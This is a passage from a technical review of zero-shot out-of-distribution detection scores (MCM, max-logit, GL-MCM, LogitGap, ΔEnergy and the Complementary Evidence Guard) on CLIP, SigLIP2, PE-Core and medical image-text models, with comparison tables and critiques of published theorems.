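ImageNet-1k has far more classes than most label sets, and De la Jara and colleagues tested whether this affects the ranking of the scores. They drew eight random subsets of ImageNet classes at each size and measured the average FPR95 on the same OOD sets. As the number of classes grew, max-logit fell further behind MCM, so part of MCM's advantage on ImageNet-1k is due to the number of classes.

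A longer list of classes gives an OOD image more chances to match one by accident. Suppose an OOD image's cosines are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its highest cosine is then, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with 10 classes, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. In the next table, the ID image has an invented cosine of 0.30 with its own class and a mean of 0.18 with the others.

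| Number of classes | Highest cosine, ID image | Highest cosine, OOD image with mean 0.18 | Highest cosine, OOD image with mean 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.226 | 0.256 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.285 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.277 | 0.307 |

Both scores separate ID from OOD images less well as the list grows, because the accidental matches come closer to the correct one. With 1,000 classes, max-logit also ranks the OOD image whose mean is 0.21 above the ID image, because the ID image's lead is no longer large enough to outweigh that higher mean, as it was with 10 classes. MCM subtracts the mean, so it still ranks the ID image first, with a lead of about 0.12 against 0.097. Real class names are often related, so their cosines are not independent, and the highest cosine would grow more slowly with the number of classes than it does in this example.

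The earlier ablation by Ming and colleagues fits this explanation, since the raw cosine fell further behind MCM as the ImageNet label lists grew. But they chose the short lists by meaning, so random subsets are a better test of the effect of list length.

Liang and colleagues found a change in the same direction on their three harder OOD sets. With 100 ImageNet classes, max-logit beat MCM (46.7% against 49.9%). With all 1,000 classes, its lead shrank from 3.3 points to 1.4.

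The kind of classes in a list can affect the ranking more than their number. Max-logit won by 23 points on CUB-200, which has 200 bird classes, while MCM won by 9 points on Pascal VOC, which has at most 20 classes of varied objects. Replacing "dog" with the names of 100 breeds makes the list longer and its classes more similar, so a score that worked well before may no longer be the best choice.

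### Flaws in the test images

The photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet's validation set has almost no effect on FPR95, but it shows that nobody had thoroughly checked the two collections for overlap.

A comparison of the older suite with a gallery of ImageNet photographs showed that visual similarity is more widespread. Most of the similar images are probably not mislabelled, since two landscapes can look alike when only one contains a listed object. Still, the finding undermines the idea that these "far" images look very different from ImageNet. OpenOOD v1.5 adds the hand-checked NINCO, but it is only a partial remedy because it keeps iNaturalist and Textures.

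The shared pool is a more serious problem for the audit, because it may contain classes from the other ID lists. De la Jara and colleagues did not remove these overlapping classes because they lacked a complete mapping between the labels. They call these results stress tests rather than strict tests of new categories. They removed only the overlap between DTD and Textures, which share some images.

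For CUB-200, max-logit's result limits how many SSB-hard images can show listed species. Max-logit accepted an average of 3.0% of images across four OOD sets, so it accepted at most about 12% of any one set. Because the threshold accepts 95% of ID birds, it should also accept nearly all OOD images that show listed species. Such images can therefore hardly make up more than about 13% of SSB-hard. MCM accepted 47.2% of SSB-hard, so most of those acceptances must be genuine errors.

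No such limit is available for DomainNet, whose classes include broad names such as "flower" and "tree". The iNaturalist images show plants, so accepting one may well be correct. With DomainNet's photographs as ID images, MCM accepted 60.0% of the iNaturalist images, almost twice its rate with ImageNet-1k. Some of that increase could be due to the overlap between the plant images and DomainNet's classes.

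Even without overlaps, the pool may differ from the images a user will encounter. The EuroSAT test measures how well a score separates satellite tiles from ordinary photographs, but someone who classifies land use is more likely to need a warning about an unlisted type of terrain. A high mean cosine with all the land-use prompts might then be a disadvantage, because the unlisted terrain would probably have one too.

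Good detection also doesn't guarantee correct labels. Max-logit had the lowest FPR95 of the four scores on MNIST, at 23.4%. But CLIP-B/16 identified only 38.4% of the digits correctly in the audit, so most of the digits that max-logit accepted would have received the wrong label.

The audit is a preprint, and its researchers use the failures of existing scores to argue for their own remedy, so independent checks matter. Ming and Li had already found the same order of MCM and max-logit on pets, dishes and Caltech-101 in 2023, using different OOD images. The preprint appears to be the only evidence for the reversals on EuroSAT and CIFAR-100.

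## How the scores rank on different image-text models

The best score for a list of classes on CLIP-B/16 is not always the best on another image-text model. When De la Jara and colleagues repeated their audit on two newer models, the best of five scores (MSP, MCM, max-logit, energy and GL-MCM) changed on seven of the thirteen lists.

### Larger and smaller versions of CLIP

The first comparison of backbones covered only CLIP models and the MCM score. In 2022, Ming and colleagues ran MCM on ImageNet-1k with a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14, and with RN50x4, a ResNet with slightly more parameters than CLIP-B/16. The columns for the individual OOD sets give FPR95 in percent.

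| Image encoder | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | 44.51 | 35.11 | 43.74 | 57.73 | 45.27 | 89.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.38 | 29.00 | 35.42 | 59.88 | 38.17 | 91.49 |

The larger transformer lowered the average FPR95 by 4.6 points and raised classification accuracy from 67.0% to 73.3%. Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models have better representations, which help with both tasks. But nearly all of the drop in FPR95 came from the two scene datasets, and the larger model was slightly worse on Textures. The larger model also divides images into smaller patches, so size is not the only difference.

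The ResNet's average is higher only because of iNaturalist, where it accepted 13.6 percentage points more of the plant images than ViT-B/16 did. On the other three sets, it matched ViT-B/16 or did slightly better.

### Two newer models

De la Jara and colleagues tested SigLIP2-B/16 from Google and PE-Core-B/16 from Meta with the same class names, prompt and OOD images as in their CLIP tests. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

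| Score | CLIP, mean of 13 | SigLIP2, mean of 13 | PE-Core, mean of 13 | CLIP, ImageNet-1k | SigLIP2, ImageNet-1k | PE-Core, ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 48.2 | 47.4 | 36.1 | 60.7 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Max-logit | 41.3 | 31.1 | 27.1 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| GL-MCM | 44.8 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Energy (τ = 1) | 63.3 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 97.1 | 95.8 | 97.2 |

Max-logit has the lowest mean error rate on all three models, and it has a lower error rate than MCM on nine of the thirteen lists. But MCM does better on ImageNet-1k with every model, so someone who compared the two only on that list would choose MCM. Its advantage there shrinks from 15 points on CLIP to 9 on PE-Core and 4 on SigLIP2.

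Handwritten digits (MNIST) and satellite images (EuroSAT) account for much of the difference between the means. Without them, max-logit's lead over MCM would fall from 16 points to 7 on SigLIP2 and from 9 points to just under 2 on PE-Core.

The ranking was most stable on lists with a single subject. On every model, max-logit was the best of the five scores for birds, dishes and pets, and energy was the best for satellite images. Max-logit was also the best on CIFAR-100 and MNIST with every model. The best score varied between models on the two ImageNet lists, CIFAR-10, Caltech-101, Pascal VOC, DomainNet and DTD textures.

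A newer model can also make a score much worse. On MNIST, replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 raised MCM's FPR95 from 31.5% to 88.9% but lowered max-logit's from 23.4% to 10.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD images, MCM accepted 61.8% of the digits on CLIP, 100.0% on SigLIP2 and 8.2% on PE-Core.

Near-OOD images remained difficult for MCM on the newer models. With ImageNet-1k as the ID data, it accepted 88.7% of the SSB-hard images on CLIP, 79.2% on SigLIP2 and 85.3% on PE-Core. The improvement was larger on OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, where the rate fell from 43.7% on CLIP to about 30% on both newer models.

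### Why MCM and max-logit change places

On CLIP, max-logit did better than MCM where the mean cosine itself helped separate ID from OOD images. This also explains how the ranking can change between models, since the mean cosine may separate ID from OOD images on one model and not on another.

On five lists, whether MCM or max-logit did better depended on the model. In the next table, the first three columns give the AUROC of the mean cosine, measured by energy at τ = 1. The last three give MCM's FPR95 minus max-logit's, so a positive number means max-logit did better.

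| ID dataset | Mean cosine, CLIP | Mean cosine, SigLIP2 | Mean cosine, PE-Core | Difference, CLIP | Difference, SigLIP2 | Difference, PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 49.1 | 68.8 | 74.2 | −8.0 | +1.6 | +14.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 54.3 | 66.8 | 51.6 | −9.2 | +10.6 | −4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 54.3 | +4.8 | +8.6 | −3.4 |
| DTD | 78.6 | 63.5 | 76.5 | +18.9 | −6.9 | +10.6 |
| DomainNet | 38.9 | 33.3 | 47.1 | +2.7 | −1.7 | +5.8 |

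On each of these lists, max-logit did better on the models where the mean cosine was more informative. DomainNet fits this pattern least well, because its mean cosine was below chance on every model.

With CLIP, max-logit had a higher AUROC than MCM whenever the mean cosine's AUROC was at least 64%. Results from the two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, largely fit this pattern. The mean cosine's AUROC was at least 64% in sixteen of their results, and max-logit's AUROC was higher than MCM's in fifteen of these and equal in the other. MCM's was higher in eight of the remaining ten.

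A user can therefore expect max-logit to work well for a list of bird species on any of these models. For a varied list such as Caltech-101, the class names are a poor guide to how well a score will work. The mean cosine was no better than guessing on Caltech-101 with CLIP, but quite useful with PE-Core.

### Patches outside CLIP

GL-MCM's mean FPR95 was 3.4 points lower than MCM's on CLIP, but 1.1 points higher on SigLIP2 and 1.5 points higher on PE-Core. Using patches still helped on Pascal VOC, whose pictures often contain several objects, lowering FPR95 by 7.4 points on CLIP, 7.1 on SigLIP2 and 3.2 on PE-Core. On DTD, GL-MCM's FPR95 was 18.6 points lower than MCM's on CLIP but 9.8 points higher on PE-Core.

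De la Jara and colleagues took the patch vectors from a different place in each network. For CLIP, they used the MaskCLIP shortcut. For SigLIP2, they took the vectors from before the pooling step that produces the image embedding. For PE-Core, they projected the final patch vectors. Similarity to a class prompt may therefore mean something different in each model, so these results don't show that comparing patches with class names is a bad idea on newer models. The researchers treat GL-MCM on those models only as a diagnostic.

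SigLIP2 also took larger images and divided them into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 patches, compared with 196 for the other two models. More patches give an OOD image more chances of an accidental match. If each patch independently had a 0.1% chance of a misleading match, 18% of OOD images with 196 patches would contain at least one, compared with 64% of those with 1,024.

### Nine checkpoints

De la Jara and colleagues later added six models, bringing the total to three versions each of CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. They tested MCM, max-logit and GL-MCM on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, weighting the five datasets equally. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

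| Model family | MCM | Max-logit | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.8 | 38.8 | 45.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 59.6 | 32.3 | 61.7 |
| PE-Core | 38.8 | 29.9 | 41.4 |
| All nine | 48.1 | 33.7 | 49.6 |

Max-logit again had the lowest average in every family. The researchers picked the extra models after seeing the first results, so this result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. The averages also do not show whether MCM still beats max-logit on ImageNet-1k.

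Even within the CLIP family, GL-MCM and MCM have equal average scores. GL-MCM beats MCM by five to six points on these five lists with CLIP-B/16, so it must have averaged nearly 3 points worse than MCM on the other two versions of CLIP. The benefit of patches in the audit may therefore be specific to CLIP-B/16, the encoder used in most of the original GL-MCM experiments.

### Does the training loss matter?

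SigLIP2's training loss suggests a reason for max-logit to do well on it. CLIP's loss applies a softmax to the cosines in a batch. For image n, with cosine s_nm to caption m, half of the loss is

−log [exp(s_nn/τ) / Σ_m exp(s_nm/τ)]

Half of CLIP's training loss compares each image with all the captions in the batch. Raising all of an image's cosines by the same amount doesn't change this half, just as it doesn't change the MCM score. The other half compares each caption with all the images, so it does penalise an image that matches every caption more strongly than other images do. But adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch changes neither half, so CLIP's training doesn't determine how high a cosine has to be to count as a match.

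SigLIP treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains. With a learned scale a and a learned bias b, the predicted probability that the two belong together is

1 / [1 + exp(−(a × s_nm + b))]

Training raises this probability for true pairs and lowers it for all others. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 100 and b is −12. A cosine of 0.12 then gives a probability of 50%, 0.17 gives 99.3% and 0.07 gives 0.7%. If an image has a cosine of 0.17 with its own caption and 0.07 with the others, raising all these cosines by 0.05 would give every wrong caption a probability of 50% and greatly increase the loss.

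The sigmoid loss may therefore make absolute similarity more informative, which would favour max-logit, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Any benefit would have to come from the embeddings that the loss produces. The loss's bias term can't be the reason, since it adds the same constant to every logit at inference and so changes neither the max-logit ranking nor the MCM score.

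The evidence is mixed. In the test of nine models, max-logit beat MCM by 27 points on the SigLIP2 family, 7 on CLIP and 9 on PE-Core. But max-logit had its lowest error rates on PE-Core, which Meta trained with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. On ImageNet-1k, SigLIP2's mean cosine had an AUROC of only 47.1%, so the sigmoid loss did not make an image's average match with the class names informative.

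SigLIP2 differs from CLIP in more than its sigmoid loss. Ham (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Distributional Prompt Learning with Visual Hierarchy for Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection*, mentions its multilingual captioning and techniques for reducing bias. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that its base-sized models gained accuracy from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. A fair test of the sigmoid loss would require training two otherwise identical models on the same data, one with that loss and one with CLIP's.

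### Medical image-text models

Medical image-text models are a harder test because the listed classes may differ only in small details of a scan. Ju and colleagues tested the original CLIP, three general medical models (BioMedCLIP, PMC-CLIP and UniMedCLIP) and three specialist models (FLAIR for eyes, QuiltNet for tissue slides and MedCLIP for radiology). Their tables cover retinal photographs, lung tissue slides and chest X-rays.

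For these two-class lists, the OOD images either show another disease of the same organ, such as glaucoma for retinal images, or are ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent for the models that classified the ID images best.

| Model | OOD images | MCM | Max-logit | GL-MCM | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Other diseases | 53.9 | 40.3 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| UniMedCLIP | Other diseases | 53.7 | 44.0 | 54.5 | 43.7 |
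| QuiltNet | Other diseases | 55.9 | 60.9 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| FLAIR | ImageNet | 76.4 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| UniMedCLIP | ImageNet | 62.9 | 47.2 | 54.2 | 45.4 |
| QuiltNet | ImageNet | 51.9 | 83.2 | 55.1 | 84.0 |

MCM was barely better than guessing at detecting other diseases. With 300 ID and 300 OOD images, an AUROC near 50% varies by about 2.4 points by chance, so small differences between the scores mean little. Max-logit's 31-point advantage over MCM on QuiltNet with ImageNet photographs and its 16-point disadvantage on UniMedCLIP are both far too large to be due to chance, so the order of the two scores again depends on the model.

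The chest X-ray test is questionable because its classes are "normal" and "pneumonia", but its OOD images show pneumonia caused by COVID-19. If the user's list of classes defines what is ID, these images are ID and accepting them is correct. Ju and colleagues also count images of the listed diseases as OOD if they come from a different kind of scanner, such as CT instead of X-ray. MCM's AUROC on such changes of imaging or tissue ranged from 39.8% to 75.9%, but there is no particular reason to expect a score based only on the listed classes to reject these images.

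The original CLIP could not classify the medical images, yet it separated them from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 99%. The medical models were worse at this apparently easy task. Ju and colleagues observed that some of them assign all natural photographs to a single medical class, which gives those photographs high scores. A model that is better at diagnosis can therefore be worse at detecting non-medical images.

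*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tested MCM and GL-MCM on UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP and found similar weaknesses. With normal lungs and pneumonia as the ID classes and other chest findings as OOD, both scores had AUROCs between 54% and 57% on both models. With healthy brain scans as ID and scans showing tumours as OOD, MCM's AUROC was 38.9% on UniMedCLIP and 56.3% on BioMedCLIP.

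In the tissue test, the ID data had only one class, described by ten synonymous prompts. This gives MCM little information, because it measures only how unevenly an image matches ten descriptions of the same thing. Its AUROC on related tissue images was 47.3% with UniMedCLIP and 40.1% with BioMedCLIP.

The wording of the prompts can matter more than the choice between MCM and GL-MCM. For the chest X-rays, Islam and colleagues replaced two prompts with eight, and MCM's AUROC on UniMedCLIP rose from 27.6% to 84.6% against ordinary photographs. Ju and colleagues also wrote prompts with more clinical detail, but their most detailed version lowered MCM's AUROC on the same model from 62.9% to 35.1% against ImageNet. More detail does not reliably help, and a user without OOD images cannot tell which prompts will work.

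The image embeddings contain more information than these scores use. On the tissue images, the Mahalanobis distance from the ID images' embeddings reached an AUROC of 80.5% on UniMedCLIP and 73.0% on BioMedCLIP, though it needs a collection of unlabelled ID images. Earlier layers of the encoder may also contain useful information. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that the best depth depends on the type of medical image. Islam and colleagues ran that paper's method on BioMedCLIP, and it raised the AUROC against clearly different tissue datasets from MCM's 37.0% to 99.5%. On the closely related tissue images, it did slightly worse than MCM, at 36.4%.

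## Scores that combine or rework the absolute and relative match

Three recent methods try to improve on MCM and max-logit with the same class prompts and no outside word list. LogitGap compares the best match with the matches for a selected part of the class list. ΔEnergy measures how much the energy score depends on the best matches. The Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG) checks the level and sharpness of an image's matches separately and rejects the image if either is unusually low.

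### LogitGap

Liang and colleagues presented LogitGap at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It needs only the image's K cosines or logits. In its basic form, it sorts them from highest to lowest and averages the gaps between the highest and all the others. This is K/(K − 1) times the sharpness, so it ranks images exactly as sharpness does and almost exactly as MCM does at τ = 1. Any real difference from MCM has to come from a refinement that uses only the N highest values:

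S_gap = s_(1) − [s_(2) + … + s_(N)] / (N − 1)

Here s_(j) is the j-th highest cosine. Liang and colleagues argue that the lowest similarities on a long list of classes are mostly noise, because those classes are unrelated to the image.

They choose N by one of two rules. The simple rule sets it to 20% of the number of classes. The adaptive rule takes up to 100 ID images and makes artificial OOD examples by blending their embeddings and adding random noise. It then picks the N that gives the largest difference between the average scores of the two groups. Because the highest cosine does not depend on N, this is the N at which the runner-up classes score highest for the artificial examples relative to the ID images. But a large difference between averages doesn't guarantee a low FPR95, because FPR95 depends on the ID images with the weakest scores.

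Changing N can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with four bird classes, the ID gull had cosines of 0.30, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.19, and the OOD landscape had cosines of 0.21, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.17.

| N | Gull (ID) | Landscape (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.033 |

At N = 2, the score is the margin between the two best-matching classes. The ID image ranks last because two gull species nearly tie. Reducing N therefore has much the same effect as lowering MCM's temperature.

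LogitGap also does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Liang and colleagues criticise the softmax for discarding the size of the logits, and give two sets of three logits that both produce a maximum probability of 0.70: (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976). But LogitGap's basic form scores them 1.540 and 1.543, so it hardly separates them either. Max-logit does separate them, with scores of 0.56 and 0.98.

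### The claim that LogitGap must beat MCM

Liang and colleagues also state a theorem that the basic form of LogitGap has a false positive rate no higher than MCM's if τ is greater than 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. MCM normally uses τ = 1, so the theorem doesn't apply to its usual setting. At a temperature near 2,000, MCM ranks images by sharpness, as LogitGap's basic form does, so the two would perform almost equally anyway.

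The proof has a more basic problem. It shows that LogitGap's false positive rate is at most the share of OOD images whose MCM score exceeds

λ_gap / [2(K − 1)]

where λ_gap is LogitGap's threshold. With 1,000 classes and a threshold of 0.1, this is 0.00005. No MCM score on that list can be below 0.001, so every OOD image exceeds it, and the proof has shown only that the false positive rate is at most 100%. A higher threshold doesn't help. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average gap, which the proof divides by K, cannot exceed 2(K − 1)/K, and the expression cannot exceed 1/K. To complete the argument, MCM's own threshold would have to be 1/K or lower, which means accepting every image. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer LogitGap, and the case for it rests on experiments.

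### LogitGap in its own tests and in the audit

The next table lists the results of Liang and colleagues, with the adaptive rule, beside those of De la Jara and colleagues. All values are FPR95 in percent on CLIP-B/16.

| Study | ID data | MCM | Max-logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | ImageNet-1k, harder OOD sets | 78.8 | 77.5 | 74.9 |
| Liang and colleagues | ImageNet-100, harder OOD sets | 49.9 | 46.7 | 44.2 |
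| Liang and colleagues | ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Liang and colleagues | ImageNet-20 against ImageNet-10 | 22.6 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| De la Jara and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | 60.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| De la Jara and colleagues | ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 45.7 | 29.2 |
| De la Jara and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| De la Jara and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 61.5 | 88.0 |
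| De la Jara and colleagues | MNIST | 30.8 | 23.5 | 50.7 |
| De la Jara and colleagues | Average over the three families | 42.6 | 40.2 | 50.7 |

LogitGap beat MCM on every ImageNet list in both studies, but in the audit its lead on ImageNet-1k was less than a point. Its largest gain, with ImageNet-20 as ID data, depends on an unusually weak result for MCM. Ming and colleagues had measured 12.91% for MCM on that test, which is better than LogitGap's 14.2%.

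Outside ImageNet, LogitGap did worse than MCM on all three lists, and its family average was 8.1 points higher. The poor result on digits is probably due to near-ties, since CLIP-B/16 misnames most digits and many ID digits must therefore match several prompts about equally well. With ten classes, the 20% rule sets N to 2, so the score is only the margin between the two best matches. In the audit, a version fixed at 20% had an FPR95 of 76.7% on MNIST.

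LogitGap can also score images after few-shot training. In tests by Liang and colleagues with one labelled image per ImageNet class, using it with ID-Like, a prompt-learning method, lowered the average FPR95 from 79.1% to 71.7%. It is therefore reasonable to try LogitGap on photographs with a varied class list like ImageNet's, but there is little evidence for using it elsewhere.

### ΔEnergy

Zhu and colleagues published ΔEnergy in October 2025. The training-free score uses the class prompts and a frozen model, and takes about as long to compute as MCM. For each image, it works as follows:

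1. Compute the K cosines, divide them by τ and add up their exponentials. Call the sum Z.
2. Replace the highest cosine with 0, leave the others unchanged and compute the new sum. The term exp(s_max/τ) becomes exp(0), which is 1.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the new sum from log Z.
4. Restore the highest cosine and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the second-highest.
5. Average the two differences. A higher value means more ID-like.

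The energy score is τ log Z, so each difference measures how much energy a single class contributes. Removing a class that supplies nearly all of Z changes Z far more than removing one of several classes that contribute similar amounts. In the earlier example of images A and B, replacing the best cosine at τ = 0.01 divides Z by about 3,400 for the ID image but by only 4.5 for the OOD image. With both replacements averaged, the scores are 4.07 and 0.80, respectively.

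The formula becomes easier to interpret when written in terms of the two largest softmax probabilities, p_1 and p_2:

ΔEnergy = −½ [log(1 − p_1 + 1/Z) + log(1 − p_2 + 1/Z)]

Zhu and colleagues set τ to 0.01. A single cosine of 0.20 then adds about 485 million to Z, so 1/Z is negligible. The rest of the score depends only on the two probabilities, which stay the same if all the cosines rise or fall by the same amount. Despite its name, the score therefore ignores the overall level of the cosines almost completely at this temperature. If the score altered only the highest cosine, it would rank images practically the same way as MSP.

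Including the second class makes near-ties less harmful. In an invented example, an ID image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.38 for two dog breeds, while an OOD image has 0.65 for one breed and no more than 0.05 for any other. MSP ranks the OOD image higher, but ΔEnergy gives the ID image 0.70 and the OOD image 0.55 because the ID image's remaining probability is concentrated in one other class. An ID image with near-ties among many breeds would still get a low score.

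### What the ΔEnergy theorems establish

The theorem comparing ΔEnergy's false positive rate with MCM's requires the highest cosine to be at most τ × ln 2. The experiments use τ = 0.01, which makes this limit 0.0069, far below CLIP's usual cosines, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. At τ = 1 the condition holds, but the shared-threshold problem remains.

The proof by Zhu and colleagues that a higher maximum cosine gives an ID image a higher score also assumes that the remaining classes contribute about equally for both images, which the theorem doesn't state. Without that assumption, a higher maximum cosine doesn't guarantee a higher score. The gull has a higher maximum cosine than the landscape, but ΔEnergy gives the gull 0.81 and the landscape 1.15.

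According to a further result, ΔEnergy puts a larger numerical distance between ID and OOD images than MCM does. The larger distance has no effect on FPR95 or AUROC.

### Results without training

Zhu and colleagues tested the training-free score on CLIP-B/16. For their main test, they randomly chose 400 ImageNet classes as ID and used the other 600 as OOD. In a second version, the ID images came from variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other artwork. Another benchmark splits ImageNet in four ways, such as dog breeds against objects. The last row of the table uses PACS and VLCS, two collections that each contain a few classes in different styles or from different sources. All figures are FPR95 in percent.

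| Test | MCM | Max-logit | ΔEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ImageNet classes against 600 | 53.3 | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| The same, with variant ID images | 70.3 | 79.8 | 67.2 |
| Four ImageNet splits, average | 25.8 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| PACS and VLCS, average | 27.2 | 53.3 | 25.9 |

ΔEnergy beat MCM in every row, but only slightly on PACS and VLCS. On the four splits, max-logit already achieved most of ΔEnergy's improvement over MCM. Zhu and colleagues also chose the number of cosines to alter after comparing one to six on the 400-class test, where altering two gave 46.4% and altering one gave 49.6%.

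ΔEnergy's result on dog breeds is hard to reconcile with its published settings. With 116 breeds as ID classes and non-animals as OOD, its FPR95 was only 0.37%, close to max-logit's 0.49%. Near-ties between breeds should hurt a score that depends on two softmax probabilities at τ = 0.01, and MSP did accept 63.6% of the OOD images. At τ = 1, the formula would rank images mainly by their highest cosine, as max-logit does. That would fit this result better, but not the 400-class test, where max-logit did much worse than ΔEnergy.

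The Waterbirds result also needs caution because Zhu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 11.0% for ΔEnergy and 33.6% for MCM, whereas Ming and colleagues had measured 5.9% for MCM on their version of the test. On the older four-set suite, Zhu and colleagues report results only for ΔEnergy combined with CSP, a detector that adds outside words. Adding ΔEnergy lowered CSP's average from 17.5% to 16.2%, but this doesn't show how ΔEnergy would do alone. De la Jara and colleagues did not include ΔEnergy in their audit.

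### The separate fine-tuning method

The same paper introduces a training method called ΔEnergy-based bound maximization (EBM). Like CoOp, it freezes both encoders and learns part of the prompt from 16 labelled images per class. For each training image, it keeps the 40% to 60% of the embedding's elements that contribute most to the best match and sets the rest to zero. It then adds a term to the usual classification loss that depends on the difference in energy between the full and masked embeddings. According to Zhu and colleagues, this helps the model both classify listed objects in unfamiliar styles and detect unlisted ones.

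On the 400-class test with variant ID images, EBM with ΔEnergy reached an FPR95 of 65.9%, compared with 73.2% for CoOp with MCM. The training accounts for little of that difference, since ΔEnergy reached 67.2% without it. Training mattered more on PACS and VLCS, where it lowered MCM's average from 27.2% to 22.2% and ΔEnergy's from about 26% to 21.0%. These results are evidence for few-shot training and should not count as evidence for the zero-shot score.

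### The Complementary Evidence Guard

De la Jara and colleagues proposed the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG) in the same July 2026 preprint as their audit. It is an add-on to an existing detector such as MCM and requires the detector's score, the image's patch vectors and, for calibration, 1,000 unlabelled ID images.

The guard also computes a level value and a sharpness value for every image. The level value is the highest whole-image cosine plus the average best cosine of ten selected patches. The sharpness value is the usual whole-image sharpness plus a measure of how far the strongest region stands out, smoothed over blocks of 3 × 3 patches. Because the parts have different scales, the guard subtracts each part's average over the ID images and divides by its standard deviation before adding them.

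It then converts the base score, level and sharpness into ID percentiles. A percentile of 0.30 means that 30% of the calibration images have a lower value. The final score is the lowest of the three:

CEG = min(U_base, U_level, U_sharp)

The numbers below are invented, but modelled on the earlier street scene with a bus, which matched "truck" distinctly but weakly. Each part's calibrated value is its distance from the ID average in standard deviations.

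| Part | Value | ID average | ID standard deviation | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, whole image | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.67 |
| Level, patches | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.025 | −2.00 |
| Sharpness, whole image | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 | +0.33 |
| Sharpness, patches | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 | +0.50 |

The image's level is −4.67 and its sharpness is +0.83. Suppose 6 of the 1,000 calibration images have a lower level, 700 have a lower sharpness and 640 have a lower MCM score. The percentiles are then 0.006, 0.70 and 0.64, and the guard's score is 0.006. With a threshold of 0.025, the detector rejects the image, although MCM alone would have accepted it. Averaging the three percentiles would give 0.449, which would mask the low level.

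A threshold of 0.05 would be too strict, because each of the three values would reject 5% of the ID images and together they could reject up to 15%. To keep 95% of the ID images, the threshold must be between about 0.017 and 0.05, depending on how often the same images fail more than one check. De la Jara and colleagues set it on another 1,000 ID images. At 0.017, each percentile depends on only the 17 calibration images with the lowest values, so a much smaller sample would make the guard unreliable.

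### Results and controls

On CLIP-B/16, CEG lowered the family-balanced FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM, 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM, 40.2% to 30.1% for max-logit, 68.0% to 32.1% for energy and 50.7% to 31.3% for LogitGap. The choice of base score mattered much less with CEG than without it.

The effect varied widely between lists, which the averages don't show. For MCM, FPR95 fell from 82.4% to 56.8% on CIFAR-100, but only from 60.0% to 53.9% on ImageNet-1k. GL-MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet-1k barely changed, from 53.1% to 52.7%, and its AUROC fell slightly. Near-OOD images remained difficult. In a separate run over all the test images, guarded MCM still accepted 85.5% of SSB-hard, down from 88.7%.

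The guard does not always match the best plain score either. In the same run, it lowered MCM's error rate on bird species from 26.1% to 4.0%, but plain max-logit's error rate was 3.0%. On satellite images, it raised energy's error rate from 16.8% to 24.1%. It is most useful to someone who doesn't know which plain score suits their images.

Taking a minimum makes any detector more suspicious, so De la Jara and colleagues tested whether the information in the extra values mattered. They kept MCM as the base score and replaced level and sharpness with other quantities:

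| Values added to MCM | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.6 |
| Random noise | 54.1 |
| Entropy | 47.2 |
| Variance of the cosines | 47.2 |
| Sharpness only | 37.5 |
| Level only | 32.0 |
| Level and sharpness | 30.5 |

Noise makes the detector worse because it randomly gives some ID images low percentiles. The threshold then has to fall to keep 95% of the ID images, which lets in more OOD images. Level alone brings most of the improvement, as expected, because the base score discards it. The patches also help, since a guard without them reached only 35.8%.

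The evidence for using the minimum is weaker. Simes' and Fisher's methods, two standard ways of combining percentiles, gave 29.9% and 30.0% with MCM. The researchers kept the minimum because one abnormal value is then enough to reject an image, although it was not the most accurate rule on these tasks.

### Costs and a milder version

CEG depends more on the task than MCM does. It needs 1,000 unlabelled ID images for calibration, and the researchers designed it using smaller samples, rather than the full test sets, from the same five tasks used for the headline results. Those results therefore don't show how well the design transfers to new kinds of images.

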